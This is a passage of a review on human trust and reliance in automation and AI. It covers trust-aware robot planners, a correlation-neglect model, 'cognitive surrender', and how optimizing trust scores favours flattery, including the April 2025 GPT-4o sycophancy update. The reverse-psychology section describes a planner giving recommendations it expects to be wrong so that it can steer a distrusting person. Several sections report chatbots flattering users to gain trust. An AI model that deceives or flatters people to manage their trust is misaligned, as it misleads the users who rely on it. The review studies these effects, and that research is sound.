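Experiments have not consistently found that people who report more trust in a system also rely on it more, so researchers can't assume that one measure can replace the other. One of Muir and Moray's plant experiments found a correlation of 0.71 between trust and use of the automation, but it had only six participants, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. Their other experiment, also with six people, found a correlation of −0.16. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study of 18 people, the correlations were between −0.17 and −0.23.

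Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, pooled these results with those of later studies. The average correlation between trust and dependence was 0.15, so trust explained only about 2% of the variation in how much people depended on automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation across people.

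The close fit of Lee's model of operators' use of automatic controllers doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the model used data from the same people from trial to trial and didn't rely on trust alone, whereas the pooled correlations compare different people. Suppose one operator rates their trust at 8 and uses the controller 40% of the time, while another rates theirs at 5 and uses it 70% of the time. Each might still use the controller more whenever their own trust rises. A change in someone's rating may therefore be a better guide to their behaviour than the rating itself.

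Some studies find a closer link between trust and behaviour across people. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), where people checked facts with an AI's help, trust correlated with following the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425) and explained 18% of the variation in agreement. But trust may not have caused the agreement. One participant said that the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence. If others judged it the same way, people who had already reached the AI's conclusion would both agree with it and trust it more.

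Patton suggests that how often people check on a system may be a better behavioural sign of trust than how often they use it. In eye-tracking studies, people who trusted automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and a third from six people.

### Why people use what they distrust

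For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about explanations of electrical engineering. The students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. They thought teaching assistants were more competent but avoided asking them for help because they feared looking foolish. They doubted the AI's reasoning and mathematics, but nobody would judge them for using it, and it was always available. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

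Pal and colleagues conclude that judgements of competence drive trust, while convenience and social costs drive reliance. Their eight interviews are too few to establish how common this pattern is, and they did not measure the correlation between trust and reliance. Students who use AI more often also don't necessarily accept more of its errors, and one said they could check its answers in private. But the interviews give a plausible reason why greater accuracy might change students' trust in a system without changing how much they use it.

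An operator with too much to do may also hand part of the job to automation they distrust, because otherwise the work won't get done. In Patton's last experiment, which asked people to identify hostile ships, use of the automation depended on how heavy they felt their workload was and, as in Lee and Moray's model, on the difference between their trust and their self-confidence. The earlier studies that Patton reviewed found no consistent effect of workload on the link between trust and dependence, but only three of them were usable.

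Greater trust may also have no visible effect because of what the adviser recommends. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Participants rated chatbot advisers 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than human ones, a large difference. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to a chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, which did not differ significantly.

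When advisers suggested an amount, chatbots averaged £36.70 and human advisers £35.90. Chatbots endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Someone who completely trusts an adviser will change nothing if the adviser endorses their plan, so a measure based on switching would record no trust.

With a chatbot, the final answer also shows little about how someone came to accept an error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers included some planted false information. People who accepted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who accepted many often skipped that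 first reading and copied whole sections. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but then used it anyway.

A count of accepted errors would not distinguish these doubters from people who never questioned the chatbot. The researchers also set time limits that made it hard to finish without the chatbot, so some participants may have accepted its answers because they had no time to check them.

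## Robots and workers in formal models: when more trust lowers performance

Records of how people use advice show how much they rely on a system, but not how much trust would give the best results. To find that out, some researchers define mathematically what a person and a machine are trying to achieve, then calculate how different levels of trust affect their joint performance.

### A robot that plans around trust

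In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people worked with a robot to clear a table of three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or moved the object themselves. The team earned points as follows.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
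|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Letting the robot take the glass is worthwhile only if the robot's chance of success is above 0.75, by the same calculation as for Marvin's labels. The threshold for the can is 0.67, and failing with a bottle loses nothing. So the trust a person needs to let the robot act depends on the object, even if the robot handles all of them equally well.

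The robot can't see how much the person trusts it. Chen and colleagues therefore used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when some of the relevant facts are hidden. It has four main parts:

- The state is the set of objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it can't.
- The actions are the objects the robot can reach for next.
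- The observations are what the person does. If they step in, low trust becomes more probable.
- The reward is the points in the table, with later points counting slightly less.

A planning program then searches for the course of action with the highest expected total. The program also needs estimates of how trust changes and how it affects behaviour. Chen and colleagues based theirs on 76 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, and stayed level or fell slightly when the person had stepped in. People with more trust stepped in less, especially for the glass. But a model that included trust fitted their choices only slightly better than one without it, and had more parameters.

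The robot that planned around trust started with the bottles and left the glass until last, while a comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass. Among 201 people online, those with the trust-planning robot stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. Among 20 people working with a real robot, the reductions were 71% and 100%. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

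However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The planner seems to have helped mainly by reaching for the glass when trust was already high.

Chen and colleagues also compared their robot with one that planned only to maximise trust. The trust-maximising robot scored fewer points. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison used 10,000 simulated runs, and the choice of robot explained only about 0.3% of the variation in scores. The two strategies are similar in this task because both must first gain a wary person's trust. They can differ once the person trusts the robot enough, since more trust then adds nothing to the score.

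The robot never failed in these experiments, although participants didn't know it wouldn't. Nobody could trust it too much, so the experiments could not show what harm excessive trust does. Chen and colleagues point out that the same method might lead a fallible robot to fail on purpose, to lower a person's excessive trust.

### When a planner gains from distrust

A planner that affects trust in order to score points may also lower it for worse reasons. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot and a person searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. Wearing it costs time, and not wearing it when there is a threat costs health. With the weights in the simulation, the costs are:

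| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

In the simulation, trust follows the Beta model, and each failure counts twice as much as a success. The person follows the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. When they don't follow it, they use their own judgement in the disuse model and do the opposite of what the robot recommends in the reverse-psychology model.

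Suppose trust is 0.3, the person uses reverse psychology, and the robot is certain that there is a threat. The loss is 61 if the person wears the gear and 110 if they don't. If the robot recommends the gear, the person wears it 30% of the time, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 61 + 0.7 × 110 = 95.3. If it recommends no gear, the person wears it 70% of the time, and the expected loss is 75.7. The false recommendation is therefore better for the team at this site. It also lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite at the next site. This makes them easier to steer, and a person with no trust is as easy to steer as one with complete trust.

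When the only reward was for the task and trust was below about one half, the planner had the robot give recommendations that it expected to be wrong. This didn't happen under the disuse model, because the robot had better information than the person and earned more reward when the person believed it. When Guo and colleagues gave the person the better information instead, the planner favored low trust.

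Their remedy was to give the robot a bonus whenever its recommendation turned out to be right and so raised trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last, so it encourages the robot to build trust early. The table shows average total reward for an accurate robot whose planner assumes reverse psychology. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | What the person really does when not following | Task reward only | With trust bonus |
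|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 | −801 |
| 0.67 | Uses own judgement | −716 | −698 |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
| 0.33 | Uses own judgement | −809 | −763 |

When people did the opposite, as the planner assumed, the team scored higher starting from low trust (−768) than from high trust (−798). The bonus then lowered the team's score by 65 points if trust started low and hardly at all if it started high. When people used their own judgement, the planner's assumption was wrong, manipulation backfired, and the bonus improved the results.

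No people took part in these simulations. The reverse-psychology model draws on research into how people treat each other, and people may rarely treat machines that way. The quality inspectors with the warning light, for example, went on following systems they thought were usually wrong. But the simulation shows that there can be a reason for a planner to lower trust even when the robot and the person have exactly the same goal.

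The size of the bonus was more or less arbitrary, which Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to fix. They give each level of trust a value V, and after each round the robot receives

bonus = γ × V(trust after) − V(trust before)

where γ is the factor by which later rewards count less. When these bonuses are added up over N rounds, everything cancels except γᴺ × V(final trust) − V(initial trust). The planner will therefore never sacrifice more task reward than the largest possible difference in γᴺ × V(final trust), and a designer can make that difference as small as they like.

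The same method can steer trust towards a target level instead of simply raising it, but the designer still has to choose the target. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) takes a similar view of human-robot teams in hazardous places. It argues for "trust satisficing", on the grounds that the trust a team needs changes with the situation, and proposes that robots adapt to signs of trust during a mission.

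### Counting the same evidence twice

The best level of trust can be below full trust even if the machine reports its evidence truthfully and the person wants to use it well. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who must choose between two equally likely answers. The worker has some evidence of their own, then learns which answer the AI's evidence supports and how strongly.

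The evidence consists of cues, each of which points towards the right answer on average but can mislead. The worker may already have some of the AI's cues. A worker who treats the AI's evidence as entirely new will count these shared cues twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. If a shared cue is misleading, counting it twice doubles the error it causes.

In the model, H is the worker's capability (the total strength of their cues), A is the AI's capability, and λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. Trust, β, is the weight the worker gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. This is closer to what other researchers call reliance, because it describes behaviour. A worker who ignores the overlap is right with probability

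Φ( (H + βA) / √(2[H + β(β + 2λ)A]) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The top of the fraction is the strength of the evidence, and the bottom is its noise. Overlap adds noise through the term 2βλA without adding any strength.

Suppose the worker has 100 equally strong cues, including 90% of the AI's cues, and is right 76.0% of the time when working alone (H = 1). The formula gives these accuracies.

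| AI's cues | AI alone | Worker with full trust | Worker with half trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.8% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| 30 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 80 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 100 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

When the AI goes from 10 cues to 30, its own accuracy rises by more than six points, but the accuracy of a fully trusting worker falls. Only two of the 20 added cues are new to the worker, who counts the other 18 twice. Half trust reduces the damage, and with 80 cues it even makes a useless AI slightly helpful.

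Under the formula, a worker with full trust never loses more than about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone, whatever the overlap and capabilities, although overtrust can make the loss larger. A loss occurs only if the AI is less capable than the worker. If the AI is much more capable, the worker does better with the AI than alone, but the AI would do better still without the worker.

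### The best level of trust

Setting the derivative of the formula with respect to β to zero gives the best trust for a worker who ignores overlap:

best β = (1 − λ) / (1 − λA/H)

In the example, this level of trust is 0.11 when the AI has 10 cues, 0.14 when it has 30, 0.36 when it has 80 and 1 when it has 100. At this level, the worker makes the same choices as someone who allows for the overlap correctly, because one bias cancels the other. The worker is still too confident in those choices, because shared cues still count for too much.

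Undertrust helps only if the AI is less capable than the worker. If the AI is more capable and their cues overlap, the best β is above 1. A worker who ignores the overlap also gives too much weight to their own evidence, and giving the AI extra weight can correct for that.

Suppose three workers use an AI that is right 69% of the time (A = 0.5), and all ignore any overlap between its cues and their own. The first is right 76% of the time and shares none of the AI's cues, so their best level of trust is 1. The second is equally accurate but already has half of the AI's cues, so theirs is 0.67. The third also has half of the AI's cues but is right only 67% of the time (H = 0.4), so theirs is 1.33. The right level of trust therefore can't be determined from the AI's accuracy alone. It also depends on the stakes, as in the example of the wine glass and the bottles.

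The model is very simplified. It assumes that the worker knows exactly how strong the AI's evidence is, gives that evidence the same weight in every case, and learns nothing more from seeing the AI's reasoning. The last assumption causes problems when Kong and colleagues apply the model to real people.

### Workers with two chatbots

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected the data for *ChatBench* by paying online workers to answer multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. Workers could chat freely with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024. The two models' accuracies differed by 25 percentage points when they answered alone, but by only 5 points when they were used by workers who had first answered each question themselves.

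Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from 315 workers who had first answered alone and whose chatbot had then recommended a definite option.

| | Chatbot alone | Worker with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Overall, workers were right 61% of the time alone and 82% of the time with a chatbot. The model predicts that double-counting does harm with weaker AIs, but these data could not have shown that harm because both chatbots were more accurate than the workers.

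Kong and colleagues estimate β at 0.285, which means workers gave the AI's evidence just over a quarter of the rational weight. They still followed GPT-4o in about 70% of the cases where it disagreed with their first answer. The estimate depends on how well a chatbot's success rate on a question, over up to 50 attempts, predicts whether the worker's final answer is right. That link is weaker when workers reject good answers, but also when they catch the chatbot's mistakes. Workers' final answers were right on about 38% of the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, so some of the apparent undertrust was probably good judgement.

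The overlap is much less certain. One method puts it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and another at 48% and 37%, which reverses the order of the two models. One of the methods also suggests that workers took account of about a third of the overlap, and the other that they took account of all of it.

To estimate the benefit of better trust, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where the worker and chatbot disagreed. The rule selected the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's success rate on that question. With GPT-4o, it selected the chatbot's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. Always accepting GPT-4o's answer would have raised accuracy by 3.3 points.

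According to the paper's abstract, the benefit of calibrating trust in Llama was "almost nothing", and the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only two numbers, while the workers could read Llama's answer and judge whether its reasoning made sense. More trust would have helped people using GPT-4o, but people using Llama were better off checking its answers.

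## Chatbots that win trust while wrong: what goes wrong when trust is the target

The online workers who used GPT-4o would have scored higher if they had always accepted its answers. Results like this are the best argument for getting people to trust AI more. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme one in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own. They then saw the answers of an AI that had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Although the researchers had told them this figure, their accuracy rose to only 49.8%. If the AI did as well as usual on these puzzles, participants got about a third of the improvement they would have got by accepting every answer.

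A manager may reasonably see more trust as progress, because a good system is no use if staff ignore it. People who trust each other can also spend less time checking. *The Role of Trust in Organizational Settings* (Dirks and Ferrin, 2001) reports that scholars in several fields broadly accept that organisations gain a good deal from trust, but have not agreed on how the benefits arise. That disagreement matters when applying the argument to machines instead of colleagues. Extra trust in an AI is a benefit only if it leads people to accept more good answers without accepting too many more bad ones.

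The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the aim of more trust, even between people. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust, and that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim". In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), she adds that trust is well placed in matters where the other party is reliable, competent and honest. Lee and See gave designers much the same advice.

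Whether raising trust also makes it better placed depends on what people do when the AI is wrong. A defender of raising trust can accept the points above and still argue that it usually does, because underuse is the more common problem with today's AI.

### Wrong advice and the answer "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to answers from a chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the chatbot's answers were almost always wrong.

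When people could consult the chatbot, "I don't know" responses fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. In the other three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and earned nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", alone | "I don't know", with AI | Right, alone | Right, with AI |
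|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, confidence rated | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right alone. They were also far more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it. People who write "I don't know" may rate their confidence very low, but that can't explain much of the gap. Even if all of them had rated it at zero, the average for the remaining answers without the chatbot would have been only about 36.

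Payment made people more careful. Among those with the chatbot, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and paid participants asked for advice less often. But they still answered far too many questions. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the second of these three experiments, a paid participant with average results would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the chatbot and 36 cents with it.

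Whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what people know at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but this doesn't follow. Nobody had told these participants that the chatbot was bad at this kind of question, and someone whose own chatbot is usually right might reasonably have trusted this one too.

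The experiments can't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the chatbot would get wrong. When they tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. With a chatbot that is usually right, people would often do better by answering more questions. The researchers also didn't measure trust. They point out that people may have stopped saying "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made committing to one feel easier, or because the AI's fluency suppressed their doubts.

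The experiments show that people don't reliably notice when they reach the limits of their own knowledge and the chatbot's. They judge their own knowledge poorly even without AI. Before testing the assistant that was always wrong, Jones and colleagues gave their two-option questions to people working alone, who were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 64%.

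### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning. The paper distinguishes this from offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem.

The experiments used short puzzles with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

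Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

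These figures can also be used to argue for relying on the chatbot. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, so people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than they did alone. If they had behaved the same way regardless of its accuracy, the chatbot would have needed to be right only 36% of the time for them to do as well as they did alone. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational and may be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

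The experiment links surrender to trust more directly than the film questions do, because participants also answered three items from the trust scale by Jian and colleagues. A person whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer from the chatbot. However, participants answered these items after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have raised the trust they reported.

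In a later experiment with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus for right answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* that this raised the share of wrong advice people rejected from 20% to 42%. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, it's unclear how much each contributed. Outside the laboratory, feedback is harder to supply than money, because people tend to ask chatbots about things they can't check.

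### Explanations that persuade

Explanations can make a system's answers more convincing without helping people tell which ones to accept. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. The students followed advice more when it was explained, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

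By those figures, explanations improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. A hospital with a good system could therefore add explanations, see its average results improve, and conclude that the extra trust was well placed. But its doctors would be catching fewer of the system's mistakes.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who had no means of checking the answers also accepted more of them, right and wrong alike, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. Only a dual explanation, which gives the case for and against the answer, made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not make them better at overriding wrong advice.

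Cohen and colleagues found that the effect depends on the task. The 27 people given visual puzzles saw an explanation after the AI's answer and could revise their choice again. Their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

In a second experiment with similar puzzles, 80 people used an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. In an earlier abstract, Cohen, Feng and Bloch wrote that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from AI errors on such puzzles. They worded this more cautiously in the revised paper, because the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The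 experiment had only 20 people in each group, too few to settle the question.

Written explanations from ChatGPT-5 clearly helped in the third experiment, which used logic questions from the law school admission test. People who saw the explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. Perhaps readers can check a verbal argument step by step but find it hard to compare a description of a pattern with the pattern itself.

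On the logic questions, people's trust ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of support, although their accuracy differed by about 25 percentage points. They rated their trust slightly higher with probabilities (4.00 out of 5) than with explanations by human experts (3.80), though they answered less accurately with the probabilities.

### Why a trust score can select for flattery

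Suppose a company tests new versions of its chatbot by asking users how much they trust it, and releases the version with the highest score. If accuracy were the only thing that affected trust, this would be a cheap way to find the most accurate version. But suppose trust also depends on whether the chatbot agrees with its users:

trust score = accuracy + 6 if the chatbot is agreeable

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot and releases the one users trust more. A frank version that is right 84% of the time gets a trust score of 84, and an agreeable version that is right 80% of the time gets 86. The company therefore loses four percentage points of accuracy, although nobody there wanted a chatbot that flatters users. If the company repeats the test with every update, features that raise trust more easily than accuracy does will tend to accumulate. Flattery can be worse than other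 such features, because agreeing with mistaken users makes the chatbot less accurate.

Fluency could work the same way. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), people found language models' arguments the most persuasive, but those arguments ranked much lower when compared on logic. Human arguments showed the opposite pattern. A company that rewarded persuasiveness would therefore have favoured the weaker reasoning.

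The best evidence on how often chatbots agree with users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery. In one test, the researchers gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The tests date from March to August 2025, so the results don't cover today's models.

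In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues compared flattering replies with disapproving ones. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions as justified or unjustified, depending on the group. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

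The questionnaire measures moral trust and performance trust separately. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues list the performance trust items as dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. People rated the flattering version 0.43 points higher on these items, on a scale from 0 to 7. So they rated a chatbot higher on qualities very like accuracy and consistency, though it differed from the other version mainly in taking their side.

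A gain of 0.43 on that scale is about six points out of 100, the figure used in the example. In the memory test by Yang and colleagues, one percentage point of accuracy corresponded to about one point of trust on the Muir and Moray items. If the two experiments were comparable, flattery would have raised trust as much as six percentage points of accuracy. The experiments used different tasks and questionnaires, so this is only a rough indication that the effect is large enough to distort a choice between two versions.

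The effect may also be smaller than that, because the comparison chatbot was told to disapprove of whatever the person had done. Some of the difference may come from people losing trust in a critic. The researchers had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, so the flattering version wasn't necessarily less accurate. The experiments with invented situations are stronger on this point, because the forum's members had judged the person to be in the wrong. The flattering reply said otherwise, and participants still trusted it more.

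A friendly, human-like style mattered much less. It had no significant effect of its own on trust, though it did change how flattery affected moral trust. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI instead of a person, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of response more likely. This update added a signal for users' approval, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened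 the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy. It released the update because of users' positive signals, a decision it later called wrong. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

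This is close to the mechanism in the example, but the signal measured approval rather than trust, and a thumbs-up may mean only that someone enjoyed an answer. The company also made several changes at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons.

The episode is also some evidence in favour of user feedback. OpenAI says it recognised the problem after two days of monitoring early use, including user feedback. People may give one flattering answer a thumbs-up and still object once they see the pattern. But this update was unusually blatant, and users might keep approving of a milder version for much longer.

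A company could choose a target that is harder to reach by flattery, such as

share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, this difference was 92.7% − 79.8%, or about 13 percentage points. A change that makes people accept everything more readily raises both shares and leaves the difference about the same. Calculating the difference requires knowing which answers are right, which is possible for puzzles and diagnoses but much harder for a quarrel between friends.

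### Whether calibrated trust is the right aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think this difficulty affects calibrated trust as well. By bidirectional alignment they mean that people and AI systems adjust to each other while working on a decision. In their example, a hiker reaches a foggy fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path, correctly stating that it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool matched its accuracy, but we can learn very little from that about whether the decision was good.

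They borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds and large ones. In a small world, the options, the possible outcomes and the goals are all known, as in Marvin's game. In a large world, some of these are unknown or can't be known. Calibrated trust, they argue, makes sense only in a small world, because it requires three things:

- a way to tell whether the AI's output is correct
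- a standard of correctness that stays the same while the person uses the AI
- a fixed set of options and goals

Benk and Sokol also point out that trusting an adviser is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience. A tool that offers one recommendation to accept or reject hides those possibilities. Benk and Sokol would have AI also help people work out their goals and options, and then choose a strategy.

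Defenders of calibrated trust have a good answer to the hiking example. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust is always trust to do a particular task. On this view, the hiker was right to trust the tool to find the shorter path but wrong to trust it to find a safe one, so the trust was badly calibrated. The remedy would be a tool that displays what its recommendation covers, which fits within the usual approach.

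The requirement of a stable standard is harder to meet, and the experiments on flattery show why. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to repair a friendship, and after eight turns of agreement no longer thinks there is anything to apologise for. By their new standard, the chatbot gave excellent advice. Whether their trust counts as calibrated depends on whether a researcher uses the person's original goal or their final one. The original goal may not be the right standard, since people sometimes ask for advice because they want someone to question their goals.

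Benk and Sokol also consider the reply that calibrated trust only needs better mathematics, such as the framework by Guo and colleagues that compares people with a rational user. They answer that such a framework works only once someone has set the payoffs, which is the difficult part in a large world. This seems to be a real limit on the framework, but it is less clear that their alternative avoids the problem. They want to judge a decision by whether its structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable, and they concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success on those grounds.

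The paper reports no experiment, and it claims only that researchers use calibration outside the problems it suits, not that trust is irrelevant. A person who lets an AI help set their goals depends on it more than one who accepts a forecast, and could still depend on it too much.
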